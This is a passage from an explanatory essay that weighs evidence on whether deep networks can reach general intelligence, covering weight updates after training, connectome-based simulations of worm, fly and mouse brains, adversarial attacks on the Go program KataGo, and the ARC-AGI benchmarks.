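The layer is a counterexample to the claim that a network with frozen weights can only look things up, because it predicts values for rules it was not trained on. But its method of learning is also fixed. Mahankali and colleagues found that even when the training examples follow a nonlinear rule, the layer can do no better than one step of fitting a linear rule. Chollet could therefore say that it has memorized a single program, linear regression, and reapplies it.

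The result also covers much less than a large language model. The proof and the exact construction leave out softmax, which standard attention uses to turn matching scores into proportions. The networks were trained only on regression. Von Oswald and colleagues expected their findings to explain only "a limited part" of in-context learning.

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, doubt that ordinary language models do this. They point out that the construction would need more than 99.99 per cent of the entries in some of a model's weight matrices to be zero, and the matrices in LLaMA-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, are far less sparse. Gradient descent on a batch of examples averages over them, so their order makes no difference, but LLaMA-7B's answers changed when the researchers gave it the same eight examples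 in ten different orders. They conclude that the equivalence between in-context learning and gradient descent is still an open hypothesis.

Their objection is to one explanation of in-context learning, and the models may well learn from their input in some other way. *From Words to Numbers* (2024) tested GPT-4 and Claude 3 by giving them pairs of numbers generated by linear and nonlinear functions and asking for further values. It compared the models with standard statistical methods such as random forests and reported that they were capable at the task, even though their weights had not been changed for it. The sensitivity to order is still a weakness, because a good learner should draw the same conclusions from a set of independent facts in any order.

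*CL-bench* (2026) tests a more demanding form of learning than fitting a curve. Its 1,899 tasks depend on 500 bodies of new material, including unfamiliar rule systems and procedures that a model has to learn from the input and then apply. *From Context to Skills* (2026) distinguishes this from the usual in-context learning, in which models pick up simple patterns from a few demonstrations. GPT-5.1, the best model in the original *CL-bench* evaluation but since superseded, solved 23.7 per cent of the tasks.

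If the material really is new, "helpless" is too strong a word, because a system that could only retrieve what it had memorized should not have solved nearly a quarter of the tasks. But with more than three-quarters of the tasks still unsolved, in-context learning at that level is a poor substitute for the learning people do at work.

### Changing the weights after training

A language model loses what it learned in context once the material is no longer in its input. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) compares language models to people with anterograde amnesia, who keep their old memories but can't form lasting new ones. The text a model reads after training changes its activations but not the weights that hold its long-term knowledge.

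Test-time training changes some of those weights to solve a single problem. Suppose a puzzle comes with three solved examples. The system makes more examples by rotating or flipping them, trains on these for a few steps of gradient descent, answers the puzzle, and then normally discards the weight changes. Chollet regards this as real progress. He reports in Deep Learning with Python that every top entry in the 2024 competition on his puzzles used either test-time training or a search through possible solutions. He calls such adaptation during the test the key component missing from classic deep learning.

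His change of emphasis matters for the argument about AGI because test-time training uses the same kind of network and the same gradient descent as before. The database objection therefore applies to networks frozen after training, and is no reason to think that deep networks must be used that way.

Some researchers have tried to make the changes last. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, built SEAL, a system in which a language model writes its own training material. Given a passage, the model writes statements that follow from it, and the system trains the model on them. The model then answers questions without seeing the passage. If it does well, the system rewards the way it wrote the statements, so over many rounds it gets better at writing useful ones. The model's own material worked better than material written by GPT-4.1, a far more capable model.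 Accuracy on the questions rose from 33.5 to 47.0 per cent, though the updated model still got more than half of them wrong.

Zweiger and colleagues also tried the method on puzzles from Chollet's collection, letting the model choose how to vary the examples and how to train on them. With practice in making these choices, 72.5 per cent of its attempts succeeded, compared with 20 per cent without practice and none with in-context learning alone. The test was small, with five attempts at each of eight puzzles, so 72.5 per cent means 29 successes out of 40. The researchers had also selected puzzles that they knew the model could solve with suitable training.

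The method takes a lot of computation because it has to carry out each proposed update to judge it. In the puzzle experiment, the system made 15 proposals for each of 11 training puzzles, so a single round involved training and testing 165 altered copies of the model. SEAL also does nothing to prevent forgetting. *STABLE* (2025), a successor, reports that later updates can overwrite what the model learned from earlier ones, just as task B overwrote task A in the example with two weights. It adds a gate that checks each update for damage before accepting it and rejects it or scales it down if necessary, which protects old learning but loses some of the new.

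Other researchers have redesigned the network itself. Titans, an earlier Google architecture, has a memory module whose weights keep changing while the model reads. Behrouz and colleagues build on it with a model called Hope. They observe that a standard transformer has only two speeds. Attention responds to every new word, while the weights that store long-term knowledge do not change after training. Brains work on many timescales, and they consolidate new memories partly by replaying them during sleep. Hope therefore has a range of memory components that update at different rates. The slower ones retain more and can partly restore what the faster ones forget.

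The team tested Hope on learning a new language, adding new categories to those it had already learned, and answering questions about unfamiliar texts. The team calls the results promising but describes the designs as proofs of concept. It also says that other recent attempts to overcome the static nature of language models need a lot of computation, depend on external components, generalize poorly or are prone to catastrophic forgetting.

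Hope is a brain-inspired system. If it succeeds on a larger scale, that will support the critics' claim that fixed weights hold networks back, but it will also support Jiao and colleagues' advice to copy more of the brain.

### Models in public use

None of this research shows that a frontier language model in public use learns lastingly by changing its own weights. In 2024, Dohare and colleagues described freezing a model's weights before release as normal practice, with ChatGPT as their example. In December 2025, Behrouz and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, still called language models "largely static" after deployment. In June 2026, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues wrote that continual learning could one day help models keep up with new facts and let coding assistants adapt to new projects without long prompts. Companies may be privately testing models that learn this way. They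 can also train their next model on conversations with the current one, but that leaves the current one unchanged.

A deployed system can change even though its weights do not. For example, a program can save notes from one conversation and add them to the input of the next. This works well for facts such as a user's name or the layout of a project, but skills are harder to write down. A violinist does not improve by rereading notes about earlier lessons, and nobody yet knows how much a model with frozen weights could improve by rereading its own.

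## Simulating real nervous systems from their wiring

To map the connections in a brain, researchers preserve the tissue after death, cut it into extremely thin slices, photograph the slices with an electron microscope and trace each neuron from one slice to the next. The resulting map, called a connectome, shows one brain at one moment. *Connectomes* (Kyllmann and Keesey, 2026), a review of the field, counts this "fundamentally static nature" among the main limits of such maps. To run a simulation, modellers must add equations that make the activity of the simulated neurons change over time, and some add rules that change the connections too. The simulation is therefore not static, even though the second premise, that people copy only something static from the brain, seems to fit brain simulation even better than it fits deep networks.

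### From wiring to activity

One of the simplest equations describes the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, a spiking neuron far simpler than the simulated cortical cells discussed earlier. Its voltage V follows

τ dV/dt = −(V − V_rest) + RI

V_rest is the voltage with no input, I is the input current and R is the cell membrane's resistance. RI is the change in voltage that a steady current would eventually cause, and the time constant τ sets how quickly the voltage responds. The first term on the right is the leak, which pulls the voltage back towards rest. When V reaches a threshold, the neuron fires a spike and the model resets its voltage.

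If the voltage starts at rest and the input is constant, the solution is

V(t) = V_rest + RI(1 − e^(−t/τ))

A neuron with a time constant of 20 milliseconds, a resting voltage of −70 millivolts and a threshold of −50 millivolts fires when its voltage has risen 20 millivolts from rest. If RI is 30 millivolts, this happens when 30(1 − e^(−t/20)) = 20, which gives t = 20 × ln 3, or about 22 milliseconds. If the voltage then returns to rest and the input continues, the neuron fires about 45 times a second. If RI is only 15 millivolts, the voltage levels off at −55 millivolts and the neuron never fires.

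Suppose the input comes through 30 active synapses. If each adds 1 millivolt to RI, the neuron fires regularly, and if each adds half a millivolt, it stays silent. The connectome is the same in both cases. Kyllmann and Keesey warn that the number of synapses between two neurons does not translate directly into the strength of their connection. A wiring map also doesn't give a cell's threshold or time constant, and it may not even give the sign of a connection, since electron microscope images contain little information about which chemicals a neuron releases and which receptors detect them.

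Neuromodulators are harder to add because they don't always follow the wiring. These chemical signals, which include small protein-like molecules called neuropeptides, can spread beyond a synapse and change how other neurons respond for seconds or hours.

A connectome also leaves out plasticity, the way experience alters connections. A modeller can add a rule for this, such as strengthening a synapse when the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one. The weights then change as the simulation runs, so the model is no longer static in that respect. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) rates plasticity on a scale from a completely static network to one that grows and prunes its own connections. Writing a rule is easy, but finding the right one for each kind of synapse requires measurements that researchers mostly don't have.

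### A worm with a known wiring diagram

The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* is about a millimetre long and has 300 neurons. In 1986, after 15 years of work, a team published a map of its nervous system, with about 5,000 chemical synapses and 600 gap junctions, which are direct electrical connections between cells. If a wiring map were enough to simulate an animal, somebody should have simulated the whole worm long ago.

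OpenWorm, a community project that began in 2011, has tried to do so. Its simulation extends from the ion channels in single cells to the movement of the body, and it can produce basic crawling. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, signals in the current version pass from the neurons to the body but not back, so the simulated nervous system gets no feedback from the body. Researchers have recorded from only a small subset of the worm's ion channels, so the project has had to estimate the properties of others from related channels in other animals. Steering by smell, steering by temperature and learning are still goals for the project. Real worms do all three. For instance, they can learn to approach an odour they have encountered with food.

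BAAIWorm, which builds on OpenWorm's cell and body models, added the missing feedback in 2024. It connects 136 detailed neurons to a body with 96 muscles and lets the body's surroundings affect the neurons. The simulated worm moves towards a chemical source in a realistic zigzag. The developers adjusted the properties of the synapses until the network's activity resembled recordings from living worms, so this behaviour did not come from the wiring alone. The model covers fewer than half of the worm's neurons and only one kind of behaviour.

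Zanichelli and colleagues describe an experiment that suggests why the wiring was not enough. Researchers used light to activate individual neurons in the worm's head and measured how signals travelled between 23,433 pairs of cells. The signals often took routes that the anatomy did not predict, because some travelled outside the synapses. The worm's genes encode more than 300 neuropeptides, yet Zanichelli and colleagues say that no simulation of the worm accounts for them. Two worms of the same age can also differ in 40 to 50 per cent of their synaptic connections.

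Fitting a network directly to recordings avoids some of these gaps, but it needs a lot of data. One team trained networks on the activity of 284 worms and could predict neural activity for up to about 20 seconds. By the team's scaling estimates, predicting the full test period of roughly two minutes would take recordings from about 8,400 worms.

Researchers have had the worm's wiring diagram for almost 40 years without producing a complete simulation, which is strong evidence that a static map is not enough. It is weaker evidence that simulation is a dead end, because for much of that time they had no way to measure the quantities missing from the map. They first used light to control the worm's neurons in 2005, and recording from most of its nervous system at once is still difficult.

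### Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project

The Blue Brain Project had the opposite problem, with detailed model neurons but no connectome. Henry Markram, who led it, promised in a 2009 lecture to simulate a human brain within ten years. In *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations*, a book excerpt in Scientific American, the Princeton neuroscientist Sebastian Seung credits Markram for the realism of the model neurons, each of which consists of hundreds of interacting electrical compartments. But nobody had mapped the connections of the cortex, so Markram assumed they were random. Wherever the branches of two model neurons touched, the simulation created a synapse with a certain probability. Researchers had already found real connections that violated this rule, and Seung expected them to find many more.

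He regarded the random wiring as a fault that a future connectome could correct. He also thought a connectome would tell modellers more about a human brain than about a worm. The worm's 300 neurons belong to roughly 100 types, so almost every left-right pair needs its own model. A human brain has many neurons of each type, so modellers could reuse each cell model many times. On this view, OpenWorm's difficulties do not carry over directly to larger brains, although they are much harder to map.

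Seung's excerpt also suggests that such simulations are less static than critics charge. Markram was known for experiments on how the timing of spikes changes synapses, and Blue Brain included rules for changing synaptic strength. Seung objected that it also needed to let neurons form and lose synapses, grow new branches and be replaced by new cells. He thought modellers could add all of this in time, but he was less sure about signals that travel outside synapses. If these turned out to be critical and too complex to model simply, he wrote, a simulation based on wiring might have to be replaced by one based on atoms, which would be hopelessly large.

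Seung's most damaging objection was that Blue Brain had no clear test of success. In 2009, Dharmendra Modha, a rival of Markram's at IBM, announced a simulation of a cat's brain. Markram called the announcement a "scam" because Modha's neurons were too simple. Seung replied that anyone can simulate a huge number of equations and claim that the result is like a brain, and he asked how anybody could know that Markram's own simulation was better. Comparing a simulation with a person becomes useful only when the simulation is nearly finished, so its builders need another way to measure progress until then.

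Noah Hutton, who filmed the project for ten years, came to share this doubt. In *The Fading Dream of the Computer Brain*, an opinion article in Scientific American, he recounts that Seung asked him how he would know whether the activity in one of Blue Brain's visualizations was right or wrong if it had looked different. Hutton had no answer. By then Markram had moved on to the larger Human Brain Project, which won a billion euros from the European Union. A year later, more than 800 neuroscientists signed an open letter objecting to its core vision of how to simulate a brain and to Markram's leadership.

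Hutton adds his own argument that software running exactly as written cannot capture the unpredictable errors found throughout biology. This is less convincing, because programs can include random events and modellers routinely use them. A junior neuroscientist at Blue Brain described the difficulty better when she told Hutton that "we can never know what's the right kind of variability", which is again a complaint about the lack of a test.

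Markram's deadline passed without a simulated human brain. Other researchers have since run simulations approaching the size of a human brain, but Zanichelli and colleagues describe these as feasibility tests with simplified neurons. The largest piece of human brain mapped down to its synapses is about a cubic millimetre. It contains some 16,000 identified neurons, and people have fully checked the reconstruction of only 104. The missed deadline is a good reason to distrust similar forecasts, but it is weak evidence about whether a simulation with measured wiring and a clear test could work.

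### Predictions from the fly's wiring

The fruit fly's connectome covers the whole brain, and geneticists can switch individual types of neuron on or off in a living fly to test a simulation's predictions.

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, connected 127,400 leaky integrate-and-fire neurons according to this map. All the neurons have the same resting voltage (−52 millivolts), threshold (−45 millivolts) and time constant (20 milliseconds). The weight of a connection is its number of synapses multiplied by 0.275 millivolts, and is negative if the sending neuron is probably inhibitory. When a neuron fires, the model adds this weight to the receiving neuron's input, which replaces RI in the equation above and fades with a time constant of 5 milliseconds. Because the input fades faster than the voltage can respond,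 each millivolt of weight raises the voltage by at most about 0.16 millivolts. A resting neuron therefore needs simultaneous spikes through about 160 excitatory synapses to rise the 7 millivolts to its threshold.

The 0.275 was the only free parameter, and the team did not train the model. They activated the simulated neurons that detect sugar and watched a motor neuron that lifts the fly's proboscis, its feeding tube. With the real weights and strong stimulation, the motor neuron fired every time. When the team shuffled the weights at random, it fired in only 1 of 100 simulations, so the response depended on the fly's particular wiring and not just on the mix of strong and weak connections.

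Next, the team used light to activate 106 types of neuron in living flies, one type at a time. The model had predicted that 11 of them would make the fly extend its proboscis, and 10 did. It had predicted that the other 95 would have no effect, but 4 of them also caused extension. The model was therefore right about 101 of the 106 types, though always guessing "no effect" would have been right about 92. Its more impressive result was identifying 10 of the 14 types that caused extension, with only one false positive. Across all 164 predictions that the team could test, 91 per cent agreed with experiment, or 84 per cent if this screen is excluded.

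Some of the successes were surprising. Earlier work had suggested that one group of taste neurons attracts flies to mild salt. The model predicted that these neurons would suppress feeding, and experiments confirmed it. The team also tested the model on the circuit that makes a fly clean its antennae. Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons connect directly to a key cell in this circuit, but the model predicted that only one group would activate it strongly. Recordings from living flies showed the same difference, which could not have been inferred from the direct connections alone.

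The model's errors are consistent with what a connectome omits. Usnea neurons matter for feeding in real flies but not in the model. When Shiu and colleagues blocked a gene in these cells that is needed to process neuropeptides, the flies behaved as if the cells had been silenced, so Usnea probably works partly through chemical signals that the model ignores. The model also had trouble with some inhibitory neurons. Its neurons never fire without input, so inhibiting neurons that are already silent has no effect, whereas a living brain always has activity to suppress.

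Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, took a different approach to the missing cell properties. They pieced together the wiring of 64 cell types involved in seeing motion and repeated it across the visual field, producing a network of 45,669 neurons and about 1.5 million connections. The time constants, resting voltages and synaptic strengths were unknown, but cells of the same type shared these values, which left only 734 numbers to estimate. They then used backpropagation to train the network to detect motion in film clips, without using any recordings from flies.

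The researchers trained 50 networks with the same wiring and compared the ten best with the results of 26 published studies. Experiments had established whether 32 of the cell types respond more strongly to light getting brighter or dimmer, and the networks' median prediction was right for all 32. The networks also correctly predicted that T4 and T5 cells detect motion in particular directions.

The wiring and the training both contributed to the predictions. Networks with the full wiring but random cell properties still predicted well whether a cell responds more to bright or dim light, so static structure alone determines a good deal. But they poorly predicted which direction of motion a cell responds to most. Trained networks that specified only which types of cell connect, not how individual cells connect, also predicted neural activity poorly.

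Even the combination did not give a unique answer. One subtype of T4 cell responds to upward motion in real flies. Some of the trained networks reproduced this, others made the cell respond to downward motion, and a third group gave it no directional preference. The three groups' average errors on the training task were 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357. The correct group did best, but by so little that a researcher without recordings from flies would have had only a weak reason to choose it.

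Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, study this ambiguity in general. One artificial network, the "teacher", stands in for a brain with a known connectome. They train a "student" network, with the same wiring but different cell properties, to reproduce the teacher's activity. They find that the wiring is often not enough to determine the activity, even when the network's task is known. But according to the abstract of a talk on the work, listed by World Wide, recordings from a small subset of the neurons can remove the ambiguity. In the fly, for example, Lappalainen and colleagues needed only the direction preference of that one T4 subtype to pick out the networks that also predicted two other cell types correctly.

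A network's activity is also easier to predict from its wiring when the wiring is sparse. Lappalainen and colleagues built artificial networks that recognize handwritten digits, then tried to predict each network's activity from its wiring and its task. When the networks had 10 per cent of the possible connections, the typical correlation between predicted and true activity was 0.85. With 80 per cent, it was 0.38. When the wiring map also included rough estimates of connection strength, the correlation was above 0.9 at every density. Real brains are sparsely connected, which should make them easier to simulate from a wiring map.

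In *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram* (2024), Seung also used the fly's connectome, predicting that certain cells help the fly see shapes. Kyllmann and Keesey report that recordings later confirmed his prediction about one group of these cells. So his objections to Blue Brain did not extend to working from wiring. The fly research also meets the most serious of those objections, because an experiment can now show that a simulation is wrong.

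### Predicting activity in the mouse's visual cortex

Nobody has a connectome of a whole mouse brain, which has about 700 times as many neurons as a fly's. The largest densely reconstructed piece is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex with about 120,000 neurons. The most accurate models of mouse vision have therefore come from recordings of neural activity.

Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, trained a deep network on more than 900 minutes of recordings from eight mice watching natural videos. The network predicts the activity of each recorded neuron from the video and the mouse's eye position, pupil size and running speed. The team then froze the core of the network and fitted only the remaining parts to new mice. They measured accuracy as the correlation between predicted and recorded responses, divided by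 an estimate of the highest correlation a perfect model could reach given the noise in the recordings.

For natural videos, the model needed less than half an hour of data from a new mouse to score above 0.65, while networks trained from scratch on a single mouse needed more than an hour. A harder test used kinds of stimulus absent from the training, such as flashing dots, drifting striped patches and moving noise. On the striped patches, the model scored above 0.55 after training on only 16 minutes of natural video from the new mouse, while networks trained on one mouse again needed more than an hour. The model also predicted the angle of line to which a neuron responds most strongly. Among the 11 per cent of neurons most selective for angle, half of the predictions were within 4 degrees of the measured angle.

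The result counts against the claim that deep networks fail as soon as conditions change. Earlier models of the mouse's visual cortex had struggled with artificial stimuli of this kind, and Wang and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to having more data. But the change in conditions was modest, since the mice were still watching a screen with their heads held in place. The model also covers only parts of the visual system.

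The success of Wang and colleagues' network is also weak evidence about whether a brain can be simulated from its wiring. Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish a simulation in a narrow sense, which matches a system's outputs, from an emulation, which produces them through the same internal causes. Wang and colleagues' network is a simulation in this narrow sense. No part of it corresponds to a particular synapse, although the values it learned for each neuron did help predict the neuron's anatomical type.

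### Learning and new tasks

None of the main fly and mouse models learns from experience while it runs. Shiu and colleagues gave the synapses in their simulation fixed strengths, so activating the sugar neurons a thousand times would not change any connection. Lappalainen and colleagues and Wang and colleagues trained their networks but held the weights fixed during testing. Real fruit flies, by contrast, remember the outcomes of past fights, and males remember being rejected by females.

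Several models can do things their builders did not fit them to do. The clearest case is the fly simulation, which, without any training, successfully predicted which neurons fire in the grooming circuit. But it simulates only the brain, not the antennae a fly would clean or the surroundings it would act in.

simZFish, a simulation of a young zebrafish, does have a body. Its developers fitted a simplified neural circuit to data on how these fish swim to hold their position when the scene around them moves. Zanichelli and colleagues report that a robot with this circuit could hold its position in moving water using only its cameras, and that the developers tested it in both controlled and natural surroundings. The task was the same in both settings, so this is some evidence of robustness but not of a general ability to take on new tasks.

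Researchers have also begun to use mouse wiring in networks that perform tasks. A 2026 paper, *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap*, describes networks that take their starting weights and layout from measurements of mouse visual cortex. These networks did better on decision-making tasks than networks without such constraints. This suggests that real wiring can be a useful starting point for learning, but the networks are only brain-inspired and do not simulate a mouse making decisions.

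For now, the second premise is largely true of the connections in simulations built from connectomes. This is more because measurements are missing than because the method is limited, since modellers already know how to let synapses change. Signals outside the synapses, which worried Seung more, could still prove to be a limit. In the worm, they often send activity along routes that the wiring does not predict. Shiu and colleagues left these signals out of the fly model, yet most of the predictions they could test were right. However, they chose two well-studied circuits that turn a sensation directly into a movement, and they expect the model to do poorly where neuromodulators play a large part. Those cases probably include memory and changes of mood or motivation, and any simulation meant to lead to AGI would have to handle at least memory.

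## Success in closed environments with fixed rules

The third premise is that the successes of deep networks depend on closed environments. This was a fair summary in 2016, when the best-known achievements were in board games and video games. The premise is harder to assess now, partly because "closed" covers several features that occur together in board games but not always elsewhere.

### Four features of a closed environment

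An environment has known states if people can specify in advance every situation that could arise. It has fixed rules if the same action in the same situation always has the same possible results. It is easy to simulate if a computer can work out the consequences of an action quickly, accurately and without danger. It has an automatic score if a program can measure success without asking a person. Closed environments are often easy to simulate, though they don't have to be, and simulation can give a network far more practice than a person could get in a lifetime.

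The ratings below are rough judgements.

| Setting | Known states | Fixed rules | Cheap simulation | Automatic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Atari games | Yes, though the screen may hide some details | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Protein structure | Partly: the possible shapes are too many to list | Yes, the laws of physics | No | Yes, once a laboratory has measured the structure |
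| City driving | No | Partly: people break traffic laws | Partly: simulated people are poor stand-ins | Partly: crashes are easy to count, good judgement is not |
| Software work | Partly: the code is visible, but users' needs may not be | Partly: requirements change | Mostly: programs are cheap to run | Partly: tests catch only what somebody thought to test |
| Conversation | No | No | No | No |

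DeepMind's AlphaFold shows that a network can succeed without simulations that take little compute. It learned to predict protein structures from the many that laboratories had already measured. Conversation has none of the four features, so ChatGPT's success at it is a bigger problem for the premise.

Every deep network has an automatic score, the error L that its training lowers, so a defender of the premise could reply that a language model has one too. But L captures what people want better in some tasks than in others. A Go program that wins has done everything people asked of it, whereas a language model can predict the next word very well and still give a false answer. The premise is more defensible as the claim that deep networks do best where the score captures the whole goal.

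### Go and Breakout

AlphaGo, a program from DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Its successor AlphaZero learned Go, chess and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) by playing against itself, without studying any human games. Its network takes a position and gives a probability p for each possible move, along with an estimate v of the final result. A search program then explores the most promising moves and the replies to them. Training adjusts the network to agree with what the search preferred and with how the game ended. Leaving out a penalty on large weights, the error for one position is

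L = (z − v)² − Σₐ π(a) log p(a)

Here z is the result of the game (1 for a win, −1 for a loss) and π(a) is the share of the search that went to move a. The first part is small if the network predicted the result correctly, and the second part is smallest when the network's move probabilities match the search shares π(a). A better network then guides a better search, and the cycle repeats.

This method depends on the features in the table. The search has to know which position each move leads to, the computer has to play millions of games, and z has to be available without a human judge. AlphaZero is therefore good evidence for the premise as a historical claim. It also partly supports Yue and Shyu's complaint that a network built for Go cannot switch to Chinese chess. The same algorithm learned three games, but each game needed a separately trained network. A later program, MuZero, relaxed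 the first requirement by learning its own model of what moves lead to.

Systems can succeed under fixed rules without repeating what people already know. In its second game against Lee, AlphaGo played a move that went against centuries of accepted practice and gave players new ideas to study. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), which collects first-hand accounts of such surprises, argues that systems trained by reward can invent new knowledge because they are rewarded for whatever works, whether or not a person has done it before. The paper makes this argument for "at least" reward-driven algorithms, so it leaves open whether a model trained only to imitate text can do the same.

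Atari games provided early evidence that skill in a closed environment can be fragile. In Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a bank of bricks. A deep network from DeepMind played the game at what researchers called human level. George (2017), in *What Can the Brain Teach Us About Building Artificial Intelligence?*, reported that changes as small as altering the screen's brightness badly damaged the network's play, but he gave no scores.

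Kansky, Silver and colleagues (2017), in *Schema Networks*, trained a deep learning method called A3C on standard Breakout and then tested it, without further training, on altered versions of the game. With the paddle a few pixels higher, A3C averaged 0.6 points per game when given only the image, and 11.1 when also given labels showing which pixels belonged to which kinds of object. The researchers' own system, which learns rules of cause and effect about objects and plans backwards from a reward, averaged 41.4. It also did better than A3C when a wall blocked the middle of the screen and when the target bricks jumped to a new place after each hit.

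The experiment is weaker than it looks. Kansky and colleagues don't report A3C's score on the standard game, so we can't tell how far its performance dropped. The scores also varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 20 points around the average of 0.6. George, an author of both papers, worked with the rest of the team at Vicarious, the company that developed the rival system. Even so, the failure is easy to understand, because the paddle had been at the same height in every frame A3C trained on, and nothing taught it that the height could change while the rest of the game stayed the same.

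George compares deep learning's successes to a catapult, which sends things through the air and is sometimes more useful than a bird, but does not fly. He would reserve the phrase "human-level" for tests that require learning from few examples and coping with unfamiliar conditions and tasks.

### Weak opponents that beat a superhuman program

Kansky and colleagues altered the game, but in later experiments with the rules of Go unchanged, a superhuman program still lost to opponents that most amateurs could beat.

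Wang, Gleave and colleagues attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022). They trained an opponent, called an adversary, on games against a frozen copy of KataGo. They could see the KataGo network's output for any position but had no direct access to its weights. Training rewarded the adversary only for beating this one program, so it did not need to become good at Go in general.

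Their first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the computer scoring rules. It won 99.9 per cent of games, but against a version of KataGo that chose moves directly from its network's output, without search. The team then barred KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result, and trained a new adversary.

The second adversary exploited a more serious weakness. It induced KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured the ring, which KataGo had failed to protect. KataGo lost more than 97 per cent of games when it used enough search to play at a superhuman level, and still lost 72 per cent when it examined 10 million positions per move. Training the adversary took less than 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo. The same strategy worked against other superhuman programs, and human experts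 learned to use it without a computer's help.

Go has roughly 10¹⁷² possible positions, and a program that learns by playing itself encounters only a tiny fraction of them, mostly ones that arise between good players. Distribution shift can therefore occur even when the rules are fixed. An opponent can legally steer the game into positions unlike those in the training games, and the program may play poorly there.

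*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences. One, which KataGo's developer had already tried, was to start a small share of the training games from positions containing rings. The resulting program defended well against the original adversary but not against new ones. One new adversary beat KataGo's May 2024 version in 56 per cent of games, even though KataGo used 65,536 visits (steps of search) per move and 64 are enough for superhuman play. Another used a different attack, which led the December 2023 version to give away two stones for no good reason. This adversary won 91 per cent of games when KataGo used 512 visits per move, but was less effective against deeper search.

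For the second defence, the team alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it. After nine rounds, KataGo usually beat the earlier adversaries. A new adversary, trained with less than 5 per cent of the defended program's computing power, won 81 per cent of games at 512 visits. It won only 4 per cent at 4,096 visits, so the defence had some effect, but the adversary from the ninth round still won 42 per cent at 65,536 visits.

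The third defence changed the type of network. KataGo's developer had suggested that its convolutional network used local clues to judge whether a group of stones was safe, and that these clues fail for large groups. For example, a procedure that passes counts of empty neighbouring points from stone to stone might count the same points again each time it goes round a ring of stones. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program built on a transformer. It played at about the level of the best humans, but an adversary using rings beat it in 78 per cent of games at 65,536 visits. The researchers suspect that the program was vulnerable because it trained only against itself.

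Most of the successful attacks exploit the same weakness. In the online discussion of *Beyond the Board*, the team's own account of the work, KataGo's developer pointed out that two supposedly different attacks both targeted rings. The failure therefore looks narrower but also more damning, because human amateurs easily learn to protect a ring, while KataGo failed to do so reliably even after training on many examples.

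Tseng and colleagues conclude that robustness will probably be even harder to achieve in open-ended settings. This is plausible, but a closed environment also helps an attacker. The adversaries could practise against a frozen copy of KataGo as often as needed, and KataGo never learned from its defeats. An attacker may not be able to practise as easily against a system used in the physical world. Tseng and colleagues suggest that a program could defend itself by updating while its opponents are still looking for a weakness. According to the second premise, deep networks lack this kind of change.

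### Race courses and city streets

Outside board games, engineers rarely have an exact simulator. In 2023, Swift, a drone from the University of Zurich, beat champion human pilots on a physical race course after training mainly in simulation. It had to handle differences between the simulated and real drone, so its success counts against the strictest reading of the premise. But the course had fixed gates and a clock, so the goal and rules were as definite as in a video game.

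City driving is a stronger counterexample, because other road users do unexpected things and nobody can list every situation in advance. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several cities. Their operators restrict them to areas mapped in detail, and remote staff can help when a car's software cannot determine how to proceed. In effect, the companies have closed part of the environment. A good safety record in such an area is evidence that the cars can handle unpredictable people, but not that they could drive safely in an unmapped town.

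### Games without instructions

Chollet's ARC-AGI puzzles come closer to the kind of test George wanted. In the original 2019 version, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the series, explains in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that the puzzles were meant to resist the memorization that had helped AI achieve superhuman results in games such as Go. The winning program in a 2020 contest solved about 20 per cent of the puzzles by brute-force search through hand-written operations. In 2024, a program using test-time training reached 53.5 per cent.

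ARC-AGI-2 followed in 2025 with puzzles that need more steps of reasoning. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of the series, reports that individual people scored 60 per cent on average, although panels of experts solved every task. It also describes a network with only 7 million parameters that reached 45 per cent on the first version, so a system evidently did not need broad knowledge or ability to do fairly well on those puzzles.

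The foundation came to suspect that developers had, deliberately or not, made the unfamiliar puzzles familiar to their models. A developer can have a model invent and solve millions of similar puzzles, check the answers automatically and train on the successful reasoning. The foundation's evidence is that Google's Gemini 3 used the standard ARC colour code in its reasoning, though its instructions mentioned neither ARC nor the code. Keeping test puzzles secret is less useful if a model has practised on a dense sample of similar ones.

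ARC-AGI-3, which came out in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with short video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has a few keys, and sometimes the ability to click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or how to win. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and the secret test games deliberately differ from the public examples. The score for each completed level depends on how many actions the player needed:

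level score = (h / a)²

Here h is the number of actions for a typical person who completed the level, and a is the number the AI took. An AI that takes twice as many actions as the person gets 25 per cent, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1 per cent. Credit for beating the human figure is capped, and later levels count for more.

At the March release, the best model tested, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50 per cent. The foundation stops a run at five times the human number of actions, so even with the squared penalty, every completed level earns at least (1/5)², or 4 per cent. The model therefore completed at most an eighth of the levels, weighted by their importance, and the penalty does not explain such a low score.

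By September, GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, had scored 62.7 per cent in one setup and 99.9 per cent in another. The difference comes from the harness, the software that shows the model each frame, passes on its moves and controls what it can remember. With the Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it writes down from one request to the next. With the Provider Adapter harness, its hidden reasoning also carries over between requests, and the system condenses the conversation when it grows long.

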